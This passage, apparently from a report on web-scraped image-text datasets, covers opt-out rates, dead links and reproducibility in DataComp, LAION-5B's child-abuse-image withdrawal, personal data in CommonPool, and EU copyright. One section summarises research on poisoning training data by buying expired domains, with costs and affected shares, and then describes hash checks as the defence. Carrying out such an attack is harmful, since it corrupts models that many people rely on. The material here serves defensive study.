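The date of capture matters more than it used to, because many sites have changed their rules since 2023. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues collected monthly copies of robots.txt files and terms of service, dating from January 2016 to April 2024, from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They covered about 14,000 domains behind the text datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They counted a domain as restricted if its robots.txt fully blocked at least one of a group of organisations that included the main AI developers and Common Crawl.

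Domains restricted by robots.txt supplied about 1% of the text in these datasets in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. By April 2024, terms of service placed some restriction on 45% to 55% of all the text. A site's robots.txt and terms of service often disagreed, partly because robots.txt has to name each crawler the site wants to keep out. On 4.5% of sites, robots.txt blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic doesn't recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

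More recent surveys cover different groups of sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), whose company sells measurements of how visible websites are in AI answers, sampled young business-software and finance companies in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*.

| Survey | Date | Sites | What counts | Share of sites |
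|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Largest domains in three text datasets | Full block on at least one listed organisation | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Random sample from the same datasets | Full block on at least one listed organisation | 3.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Thousand most visited | Full block on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Million most visited | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
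| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million in five countries | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.7% to 3.8%, by country |
| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startups | Block on at least one AI training crawler | 3.2% |

The lower figures for 2026 come from different populations and measures, so they don't show that sites are dropping their opt-outs. The clearest pattern is that popular sites opt out much more often than ordinary ones. Opt-out rates also vary by subject. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 14% of news and entertainment sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Image-text datasets draw heavily on online shops, so they may have lost less material to opt-outs than text datasets.

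An opt-out may not be the site owner's own decision. Lawenda traced 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones to a single e-commerce platform, Shoptet, which appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60% of Shoptet's Czech and Slovak shops had the line. Without that line, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. On platforms where owners had to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% did. Groth and Moreau say a good system should record "the provenance of provenance", which here would include whether the shop owner or the platform wrote the line. Whether a platform's default counts legally as the rights holder's choice is unsettled.

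Surveys based on Common Crawl also miss many sites that have opted out, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets into the archive. Lawenda measured the effect by drawing 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Of the domains that responded, 4.3% had opted out, compared with 2.9% of the Slovak sites on a list made from Common Crawl.

Some publishers now refuse all crawlers by default instead of naming each one they want to block. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the newspaper's owner, Dow Jones, switched in May 2026 to refusing all automated programs except those on an approved list. Around 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now refuse programs by default. Unlike a ban on GPTBot, such a rule also applies to someone downloading pictures from LAION's links, if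 their software checks robots.txt. But it covers only addresses on the publisher's own site, so a copy of a newspaper photograph on Pinterest comes under Pinterest's rules.

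## Reproducing a model when only the links were kept

Even a perfect provenance record can't restore a picture that its host has deleted. Someone who wants to repeat a training run from a published index of links has to download the pictures again, often years later, and will probably get fewer of them than the original builder did. How much this loss matters depends on what they want to reproduce.

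### Four levels of reproduction

Suppose a laboratory trains a CLIP model on the pictures from an index of links and publishes its accuracy on ImageNet. A second laboratory could mean four things by reproducing this work. An exact rerun means training on the same files in the same order. A re-download means following the links in the same index and training on whatever arrives. A fresh collection means applying the published method to newly gathered pictures. A matched result means trying to reach the same accuracy with any data.

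| Level | What the second laboratory needs | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The files, their order, the code and settings, and similar hardware | What a particular picture contributed to the model |
| Re-download | The index, working links and the download settings | Whether one way of choosing data beats another on this index |
| Fresh collection | A full description of the method | Whether the method works beyond one dataset |
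| Matched result | The test and the published score | Whether the same accuracy is possible without the original data |

Small changes in the data can prevent an exact rerun because CLIP learns by comparison, so what it learns from a picture depends partly on which other pairs are in the same batch. If one picture drops out, all the later ones move up a place and later batches group the pairs differently. Even with identical files, processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

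If even one link in an index is dead, the training run cannot be repeated exactly from that index. A builder who wants exact reruns to be possible has to keep the files, and can share them only if the rights allow it, as they do for public-domain pictures.

### How many links still work

The best-measured case is DataComp-medium, a random subset of CommonPool with 128 million image-text pairs. Every link worked when the curators downloaded the pictures, before they released the index in April 2023. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) report that they could download only 119 million of the pictures. In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that they got 99.6 million and that about 22% of the links no longer worked in June 2024. Lee and colleagues could access 98.3 million.

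*Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.12 billion valid links among the 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, the curators' best selection from the full pool.

| Dataset | Who counted | Date | Retrieved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-medium | Wang and colleagues | Checked June 2024 | 99.6 of 128 million | 78% |
| DataComp-medium | Shechter and Carmon | Published March 2025 | 119 of 128 million | 93% |
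| DataComp-medium | Lee and colleagues | Published November 2025 | 98.3 of 128 million | 77% |
| DataComp-1B | Chun and colleagues | Published October 2024 | 1.12 of 1.39 billion | 81% |
| OBELICS (documents) | Wang and colleagues | Checked June 2024 | 70.5 of 141 million | 50% |

These shares don't fall steadily with time. Shechter and Carmon published nine months after the June 2024 check but had 19 million more pictures. They most likely downloaded theirs earlier. A laboratory can download a dataset once and use the copy for years, so a paper's date is a poor guide to the age of its data.

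Download settings also affect how many pictures are recovered. With img2dataset's default settings, a slow server looks the same as a dead link. Some hosts also block automated programs. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) encountered both deleted pictures and such blocks when they tried to rebuild part of Incidents1M, a links-only collection of disaster photographs. Their program retried failed links after increasingly long pauses, which should recover some pictures that a single attempt would miss.

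The low figure for OBELICS comes mostly from a different way of counting. OBELICS consists of web documents that alternate text and pictures, and Wang and colleagues discarded any document with a picture that failed to download. If each link independently has a 78% chance of working, a document with one picture has a 78% chance of being kept and a document with four has a 37% chance. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because the pictures in a document often sit on the same server and stay available or disappear together. Documents with few pictures are still more likely to be kept, and the usable ones averaged about two pictures each.

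Whenever a download failed for good, Giano and colleagues' program took another link from the roughly 1.7 million remaining, until it had exactly 100,000 pictures. As a result, you can't tell from the size of the finished set how many links were dead. Anyone who repeats the procedure later will also get 100,000 pictures, but some will be different. To get the same set, they would need a list of the links that worked the first time, and those links would still have to work.

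### How much two laboratories share

Two laboratories that each retrieve 77% of the pictures in an index may have less than 77% of it in common. If the same links are dead for both, they share the full 77%, which is 99 million pictures for DataComp-medium. If their losses are independent, they share only about 59% (0.77 × 0.77), or 76 million.

The truth is usually somewhere in between, because a deleted picture is missing for everyone while a timeout affects one laboratory on one day. Call the share of links that are dead for everyone *d*, and assume that all other losses are independent. Each laboratory then retrieves 0.77/(1 − *d*) of the live links, and the share of the index that both retrieve is:

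(1 − *d*) × (0.77/(1 − *d*))² = 0.77²/(1 − *d*)

If 15% of links are dead for everyone, the two laboratories share about 70% of the index.

The sizes of two of the real copies put limits on their overlap, without any assumptions about the losses. Of the 128 million pictures in the index, Shechter and Carmon had 119 million and Lee and colleagues had 98.3 million. Between 89.3 million and 98.3 million links must therefore have worked for both groups, which is 70% to 77% of the index.

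### What missing pictures do to the results

Every team in CommonPool's competition trains the same model, so researchers can measure how missing pictures affect the results. In DataComp-medium, each team trains on 128 million examples, repeating pictures as necessary, and tests the model on 38 tasks. Several earlier teams published the identifiers of the pictures they chose. Shechter and Carmon took five of these selections, kept only the pictures that were in their own copy of 119 million, retrained the models and compared the scores with the published ones.

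Four of the five selections scored 0.1 to 1 percentage point lower on ImageNet than their creators had reported. The fifth scored 0.9 points higher, and its creators had worked from an even less complete copy, with 110 million pictures. Shechter and Carmon conclude that the differences come mainly from the size of the pool.

One of their comparisons doesn't fit that explanation well. The original model trained on a selection called HYPE+DFN used only 116 million pictures, fewer than Shechter and Carmon had, yet it scored 1 point higher on ImageNet and 1.9 points higher both on matching pictures with captions and on VTAB, a varied group of image tasks. Which pictures are missing may matter as well as how many, and two training runs on the same pictures can differ somewhat by chance.

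A one-point loss is small, but competing methods are often only a point apart. The strongest earlier entry, which combined three filters, had a published average of 38.8% over the 38 tasks. Shechter and Carmon's best average was 37.8%, a point lower. But when they retrained the earlier entry on their own copy of the data, it also scored 37.8%. Retraining barely changed their lead on ImageNet, where their best model scored 40.1%, against 38.2% for the earlier entry as published and 38.1% after retraining.

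Losing more of the pictures seems to lower scores more. One of the three filters is DFN, from researchers at Apple. Models trained on its selection averaged 37.3% with the full pool, 36.4% with Shechter and Carmon's copy, and 34.5% in the test by Wang and colleagues, who had 99.6 million pictures. Some of that drop may come from repetition. Wang and colleagues kept the 15% of pictures that the filter scored highest. Because their pool was smaller, this left fewer pictures, and the model went through each one eight or nine times instead of about seven. Other differences between the two set-ups may also have contributed.

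The safest way to compare methods is to train all of them on one local copy, as Wang and colleagues did with every rival method in their competition results. This takes more computing than copying scores from other papers. Chun and colleagues used both approaches. After 1.28 billion training examples each, their model, ProLIP, scored 67.8% on ImageNet and a CLIP model scored 67.2%. After ten times as much training, ProLIP scored 74.6%, which they compared with 73.5% for a CLIP model that others had published. That model's makers presumably had a different local copy of DataComp-1B, so differences in the pictures might account for part of the gap.

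### Whether the missing pictures are different

Average accuracy should hold up best when the missing images resemble the ones that remain. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded CommonPool's subset of 12.8 million pairs in April 2025 to look for personal information. Their paper, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, lists unavailable images among the possible sources of bias in the audit.

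In DataComp-medium, Lee and colleagues could access 76% of the pictures with English captions, and their counts imply 78% for the rest. This is a rough check, but the small difference gives no sign that re-downloading would badly distort the mix of languages.

Losing a whole host's images could be more serious. If one of the fifty largest domains closes or starts blocking downloads, all its pictures disappear together. If it hosted mostly product photographs from online shops, a later model might get worse at recognising certain products while its average over 38 tasks hardly changed. Curators also delete rows, usually because of their content, so those losses aren't random either.

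Findings about rare content are less secure than averages. An audit of a late copy can confirm that a kind of content was there but can't rule it out. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 images in CommonPool show people's résumés. If someone took a résumé offline in 2024, Hong and colleagues could not have found it in 2025, but a company that downloaded the indexed images in 2023 may well have trained on it.

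An index is weakest as evidence of whether a model trained on a particular picture, such as the photographer's lighthouse. With the DFN filter, Wang and colleagues trained on 15 million of DataComp-medium's 128 million pairs, or 12%, so any given picture in the index was most likely not used. Shechter and Carmon's data-selection program, by contrast, repeated some pictures up to 56 times. To find out whether the lighthouse was left out or repeated, the photographer would need the laboratory's own records or membership inference, a statistical test on the finished model.

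### When a link delivers a different picture

A link can also keep working but deliver something else, which is called content drift. Suppose the travel blog's host replaces the lighthouse photograph with a grey "image not available" graphic at the same address. The index still has the old caption, so a later download pairs the graphic with a description of a lighthouse. Unless someone checks the file, it counts as a successful download. Lee and colleagues retrieved a picture from 77% of the links, but the share that delivered the original picture is probably lower.

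Someone could also change the pictures on purpose. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a domain name's registration expires if its holder stops paying, and anyone else can then register it. The new holder decides what every later user of the index receives from that domain.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues calculated what share of the pictures in each of ten links-only datasets a person could have controlled by spending $1,000 on expired domains. The share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79%, and tended to be higher for older datasets because more of their domains had lapsed. They estimate that $60 could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

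Earlier experiments had found that tampering with 0.01% of the training data, or sometimes less, can make a model misclassify a chosen target. In those experiments, the attacker could also alter the captions. Someone who takes over a domain can change only the pictures, because the captions are fixed in the index. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

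A change in a domain's ownership can hinder reproduction even without malice. If one laboratory downloads the pictures linked in an index before a domain changes hands and another does so afterwards, they will train on different pictures but name the same dataset in their papers.

### Checking files with content hashes

Carlini and colleagues recommend content hashes as the defence. The curator computes a hash of each file when collecting it and publishes the hashes with the links. The user's program then hashes each file it downloads and discards any whose hash differs from the published one. With a cryptographic method such as SHA-256, changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second picture with the same hash. A new owner of a domain could therefore make pictures disappear from later copies but couldn't replace them unnoticed.

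Other datasets besides CommonPool also have such protection. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets they examined about the problem, and the maintainers of six now follow their recommendations for checking files. The researchers also contributed code for these checks to the most popular download program.

Hashes also help link datasets to each other. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) released new machine-written captions for about 490 million pictures, two-thirds of them from DataComp, without the pictures themselves. The release has fields for each picture's link and SHA-256 hash, which help users match captions to pictures. Anyone can repeat the text-only parts of the audit, such as measuring how often captions open with the same words, but they still need the pictures to check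 whether the captions describe them correctly.

Exact hashes also reject harmless changes. A host may recompress its pictures to save bandwidth, or resize or crop them for a new page design. Any of these changes the bytes, so the hash no longer matches, even though a person might see no difference after recompression. A laboratory that rejects every mismatch will lose some good pictures, but without any check it would accept whatever the servers send. A fingerprint based on a picture's appearance would tolerate recompression, but it might also accept a picture that someone had subtly altered.

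The hashes also have to be checked before img2dataset resizes and recompresses the pictures, because after that the saved files won't match the curator's hashes even if the downloads were perfect. A laboratory that wants to prove later which originals it received has to record their hashes before that step.

If laboratories kept hashes of their files, they could compare the lists and measure exactly how much their copies overlap, without exchanging any pictures. But they couldn't recover a lost file from its hash. Keeping the files solves that problem, although it also preserves any mistakes in them. Carlini and colleagues note that an archived copy of Wikipedia can contain vandalism that editors removed minutes after the archive was made.

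### When nobody published the links

A web-scraped dataset can't be downloaded again without an index of its links. OpenAI never released one for the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, so outsiders could only collect new data or try to match the model's results.

LAION's researchers did both, and their model came close to OpenAI's accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP models trained on DataComp-1B later did better than the original. Shechter and Carmon also mention that Xu and colleagues tried to rebuild OpenAI's data pipeline and produced a model that outperformed CLIP. These projects showed that other groups could reach CLIP's accuracy with pictures from the public web, without anything unique to OpenAI's collection.

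LAION's replication of CLIP couldn't establish what was in OpenAI's collection. LAION's model was 2.8 points less accurate than OpenAI's, and the cause might be the pictures, the details of training or both. Nobody can separate these without training on OpenAI's data. A higher score wouldn't mean a closer copy either, because a model can beat CLIP after training on a very different set of pictures. If a replication makes the same odd mistake as OpenAI's model, that suggests web data in general may be responsible, but it doesn't show which pictures led OpenAI's model to make the mistake.

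LAION's replication wasn't fully independent. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to decide which image-caption pairs to keep, so OpenAI's private data indirectly shaped the public dataset. If CLIP was bad at recognising some kind of object, it would tend to give low scores to correct captions of that object, and LAION would have dropped those pairs. A model trained on the remaining pairs could then share CLIP's weakness just because of the filtering.

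Private data can also influence public research through a model's weights. Apple's researchers trained DFN, a data filter, on about 350 million private image-text pairs. Shechter and Carmon tried to reproduce it with CC12M, a public set of 12 million pairs, starting from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP. Models trained on data selected by the reproduced filter scored 34.2% on ImageNet, compared with 36.7% for data selected by Apple's filter. Both figures come from the same 119-million copy, so dead links can't explain the gap. The reproduction lacked both Apple's private data and some of its later improvements to the method, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

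At an early stage of the reproduction, starting from OpenAI's weights gave 29.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.1% from random weights. Shechter and Carmon describe their whole method as relying only on public resources. That is fair in that anyone can download OpenAI's weights, but the images used to train them are still secret.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit when they compared DFN with their own filter, UniFilter. Used alone, the two filters gave average scores within 1.5 points of each other over the 38 tasks. On a test of recognising pet breeds, however, accuracy was 52.5% with DFN and 38.0% with UniFilter. They suspect that Apple's private dataset covers the names of many pet breeds. They may well be right, but only someone with access to the dataset could check.

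## Removing items from a dataset that others have already used

A laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment needs the dataset to stay unchanged, but victims of abuse, people who appear in the images and rights holders may be entitled to demand that items be removed. Unlike losses from broken links, these removals are deliberate, and the person who requests one usually wants every copy of the item deleted.

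### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Around September 2023, someone told the Stanford Internet Observatory that LAION-5B seemed to contain illegal images and that they couldn't get anyone to act. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, described what followed in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). People had suspected for some time that the dataset included child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but nobody had measured it, partly because ordinary researchers can't legally search for such images.

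Thiel's group submitted image links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches the picture at each link and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The researchers never viewed the material. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the group reported matches to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

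The group published its results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). It had found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside bodies validated 1,008 links, about a third of them. Around 30% of the links the group checked were already dead, so the count leaves out pictures that earlier downloaders may still hold. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times the number found.

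LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Its staff already knew of the risk, however. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes an earlier message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that they had tried to remove such links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

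### Cleaning the index without opening the links

LAION had to identify the illegal links without looking at what they led to. It used content hashes of the images in LAION-5B, which it had computed in early 2023 after Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could replace pictures at expired domains. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre gave LAION 16.2 million of these hashes between them, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION's program compared them with its own and removed every row that matched.

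LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The lists produced 2,861 matches in total, presumably because some links were on more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands. But 2,236 is an upper bound only for images that LAION's partners already knew about in July 2024 and whose files matched exactly. Exact hashes miss resized copies of known images, and the lists don't include unreported images, so LAION's count doesn't rule out Thiel's higher guess.

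Publishing the corrected index also risked exposing the illegal links, because platforms that host datasets usually keep a record of every change. Thiel explained to Hendrix that an update deleting only those links would have given the public a list of them. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other pairs as a precaution, so that the difference between the old and new versions consists mostly of unrelated material.

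LAION released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs, some 320 million fewer than the original. LAION says it removed about 65 million pairs for one of the two versions and 176 million for the other, stricter one, which leaves well over 100 million of the reduction unexplained.

### Index, host, local copy and model

Removing a picture can mean four different things, and each requires action by someone else.

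| Removed from | Who can do it | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Curator | New users don't get the link | The picture online, older copies of the index, local copies, models |
| Host | Website or hosting company | Later downloads from that address fail, whichever index people use | Copies on other sites, captions in the index, local copies, models |
| Local copy | Each company or laboratory that has one | The holder can't train on it again | Everyone else's copies, models already trained |
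| Trained model | Model builder | A new model that learned nothing from the picture | Old weights that other people have downloaded |

Removing an item from its host site affects the most future users, but it can be slow. LAION called it a worrying sign that about 1,000 links to already known abuse images still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset. Removal from one site also leaves copies on others, like the lighthouse photograph on Pinterest. Hong and colleagues traced one image of a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool linked to a copy on another site.

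Nobody knows who has local copies of LAION-5B. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers advised anyone who had built training sets from it to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material". LAION's less drastic method is to compare the old index with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new one, which removes the illegal links without identifying them. This depends on each holder choosing to do it. Thiel thought nobody was sure of the legal position of someone who unintentionally held about a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion.

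Deleting files doesn't alter a model already trained on them. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on LAION-5B. He wanted platforms to stop distributing models that lacked safeguards. It is uncertain how much the illegal images affect the models' output. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says their presence doesn't necessarily have a drastic influence on output but "likely does still exert influence".

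### What researchers used instead

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available even after its original download page was deprecated. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues got it from a mirror, a copy on someone else's page, for *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They wanted to know which things image generators draw more or less often than they appear in real pictures. They needed captioned pictures from LAION-5B but could no longer get them, so they took 10,000 image-caption pairs with working links from the stricter English version of Re-LAION.

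They therefore compared models trained on the old dataset with pictures from the new one. This probably matters little for their finding that a model seldom draws bird feeders. It would matter for subjects that LAION's precautionary filters removed more often, because a model might seem to draw a subject too often when that subject had been common in its training data.

Other groups have built new datasets on the cleaned release. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models*, selected 19 million high-resolution pictures from it and gave them machine-written captions. The MONET dataset started from the older English part of LAION-5B but kept only the pairs that were also in the stricter Re-LAION version. This check removed 1.29 million images, and further safety filters removed another 1.19 million, leaving 118.6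 million (*MONET*, 2026). Someone who still had the 2022 index and never compared it with Re-LAION would have kept the images that LAION deleted.

### Personal data in CommonPool

Abuse images are a special case because they are illegal almost everywhere and specialist organisations keep lists of them. Most requests for removal concern pictures that are legal in themselves but reveal something private. Hong and colleagues' audit gives the best estimate of how common such pictures are in CommonPool.

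The researchers downloaded 12.8 million image-caption pairs, 0.1% of the full pool. They used one program to read the text inside the images and another to flag possible names, identity numbers and other personal details in that text and in the captions. The second program made many mistakes, often taking random digits for account numbers, so the researchers looked at flagged items themselves and counted only those they could confirm. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

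Their estimate for résumés shows how much checking one category takes. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible documents and obvious fakes left 805. They then searched for each person online and accepted a résumé only if a public profile or news article matched it on at least three details, such as employer, city and year of graduation. That left 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole pool, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably much higher, since most people with a genuine résumé may not have a matching public profile. Some of the 168 listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

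Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's face blurring by running a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition reported a face where the curators' detector had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and found 854 with human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 false alarms. At that rate, CommonPool would contain between 100 and 119 million pictures with human faces that the default settings don't blur. Rekognition misses faces too, so the real figure is probably higher. But most of the missed faces were tiny, often under 400 square pixels, and few people could recognise someone from a face that small.

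Even with better face detection, users can switch the blurring off, and a blurred photograph may have the person's name in its caption. EXIF data can also reveal where someone took a picture. About 102,000 pictures in the subset had location tags, and in a sample of 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave precise coordinates.

### Why "publicly available" doesn't settle the matter

Hong and colleagues, who include legal scholars, argue that it is a weak defence for a builder to say the data was already on the public web. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for personal data that anyone can see online. Whoever uses the data needs a lawful basis, and people can ask for its deletion.

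Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but define it more narrowly than the phrase suggests. For material that people post themselves, a company must have a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made it public. Hong and colleagues contend that a company can't have such a basis when a program collects billions of pictures, because the program can't distinguish a deliberate post from a leak or from something meant for a small audience.

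This is their reading of the statutes, and they cite no court that has applied it to a training dataset. Their reading is more convincing for some pictures than for others. They found that about 113,000 items in the subset named celebrities, and many of those probably came from news sites, which the American laws largely exempt as widely distributed media. That exemption doesn't cover a leaked passport. A company therefore can't defend the whole collection on the grounds that some of it is public, though one leaked passport doesn't make every picture unlawful.

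The laws also apply differently to different parties. California's law covers businesses above a certain size, so it may not cover a university group that compiles an index but would probably cover a large company that trains on the pictures. The GDPR makes some allowances for research if there are safeguards. Even where the right to deletion is clear, a company may be unable to find one person among billions of pictures.

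### The patient's photographs

In 2022, an artist found photographs from their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. According to Hong and colleagues, a LAION author replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images".

This reply makes some sense. If LAION had deleted the row, the photographs would still have been online, whereas deleting them from the website would also have stopped future downloads through LAION's index. But LAION could delete the row without the website's help, and as long as the row stayed, each new user's program would try to fetch the photographs.

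The patient has an unusually good legal argument. The GDPR gives health data extra protection unless people have clearly made it public themselves, and this patient hadn't published anything. Leaked information wouldn't count as lawfully public in California either. Copyright is less likely to help, since the patient probably didn't take the photographs.

In practice, though, the patient has fewer ways to get images removed than child-protection bodies do. No organisation gave LAION a list of hashes for leaked medical photographs. The patient has to find the pictures, then contact the curator, the website and every company that might have a copy. LAION's creators had recommended their public search tool for finding personal images, but it later went offline. Salvaggio (2024) reports in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* that several other sites for searching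 LAION's data closed within two weeks of the Stanford report.

LAION has since been more willing to remove private material. In 2024, the campaign group Human Rights Watch gave it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm that only some of them did, but it removed every link that matched.

### Possible remedies

Numbered releases would reduce the conflict between removal and reproducibility. The curator never edits a release. To remove items, the curator withdraws the old release and publishes a new one with a note that states how many items were removed and why. In their papers, researchers name the release they used. After a withdrawal, other laboratories can't rerun an experiment on the original data, but they can repeat it on the new release and see whether the result holds.

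Average accuracy will probably stay about the same, but Re-LAION-5B lost more than 5% of its rows, many of them because of their content, so results about that kind of content may change. Thiel pointed out that some researchers still need to study how the original material affected Stable Diffusion 1.5. A closed archive with supervised access might work for private but lawful pictures. Only bodies with legal authority to hold the illegal images could keep an archive of them.

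People with local copies of a dataset can use a removal list to find what to delete, but others can use it to find the sensitive material. LAION hides a few sensitive links among millions of others, which works for a large clean-up every few years. This is awkward when a single patient wants pictures removed, because a curator would have to delete thousands of harmless pictures to hide a handful, or make the patient wait for enough other requests to arrive. A list of hashes avoids publishing the links, and LAION suggests adding irrelevant hashes so that nobody can use the list to find the sensitive files. But people with copies can use such a list only if they recorded the hashes of the original files.

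Someone also has to run the removal process. The Stanford Internet Observatory observed that it is hard to clean or stop the distribution of a dataset with "no central authority that hosts the actual data". An accountable steward, meaning a named organisation, would receive requests, check them privately, issue new releases and notify users. Researchers who find something illegal would also have an obvious place to report it before they tell the press.

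Re-LAION's users must state their affiliation before they get access, so LAION could in principle tell them about later removals. Nobody could notify everyone behind CommonPool's more than two million downloads. But LAION still disclaims responsibility for what its links lead to, and a steward without a contract or legal power can only ask users to delete their copies. Registration also makes the data less open, though that seems a reasonable tradeoff for being able to reach the people who have it.

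Retraining without an item is the surest way to remove its influence from a model, but it takes as much computation to remove one photograph as a million. It also doesn't change copies of the old weights on other people's computers. Hong and colleagues mention methods that need less computation, such as machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to suppress what it learned from particular examples. They warn that further training can sometimes make it easier to extract training pictures. Cleaner data also doesn't guarantee a safe model. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* describes a 2026 study suggesting that people can get around the removal of children's images from training data.

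Retraining a model for every removal request would be disproportionate. A builder could delete the picture at once, leave it out of the next model's training data, and withdraw the current model if it can reproduce the picture or causes serious harm in other ways.

### The penalty for openness

The case for withdrawing LAION-5B was strong. Each new user would have downloaded a new copy of the images, including the illegal ones, and LAION had no safe way to correct the index quickly. The revision took eight months, and leaving the dataset online until then would have made research easier but further harmed children who had already been abused.

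Outsiders found the problem only because LAION had published its index, as Thiel told Hendrix. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI didn't have to withdraw DALL-E's training set, because nobody outside the company could examine it. A company that watched what happened to LAION might reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish nothing.

Some developers may have responded to scrutiny of datasets by disclosing less about their training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI named LAION as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the training data for its 2024 model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. The paper suggests that scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may explain the change. Lawsuits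 and competition could also explain it, and many companies were already secretive before 2023.

This is a reason to check closed datasets too, as Thiel also wanted, though it didn't justify keeping LAION's links online. A company could run the same hash comparison as LAION on its private files without publishing them, then delete any matches and report them to a child-protection body. Outsiders would still need some way to know that the company had checked all the files it trained on.

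## What copyright law allows a collector to copy, keep and pass on

Copyright law treats downloading a picture, storing the copy, giving it to someone else and training a model on it as different acts, and permission for one doesn't always cover the others. A university that keeps its downloads so that others can check its results therefore needs a legal right to keep them, and perhaps a separate right to share them.

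### The two European exceptions

In the EU, copying a protected work, even temporarily, generally requires the owner's permission. The 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 is for research organisations and for institutions such as libraries and museums, while Article 4 is for everyone, including companies.

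| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No | Yes |
| How long copies may be kept | No fixed limit, if kept for research, including to verify results | As long as the mining requires |
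| Storage | With appropriate security | No specific rule |

Both exceptions allow the collector to copy works but not to publish the copies. They are also subject to the "three-step test", under which an exception may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

Each member state writes the directive into its own law. In Germany, where LAION is based, the research exception is section 60d of the Copyright Act and the general one is section 44b.

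### Downloading pictures to build an index

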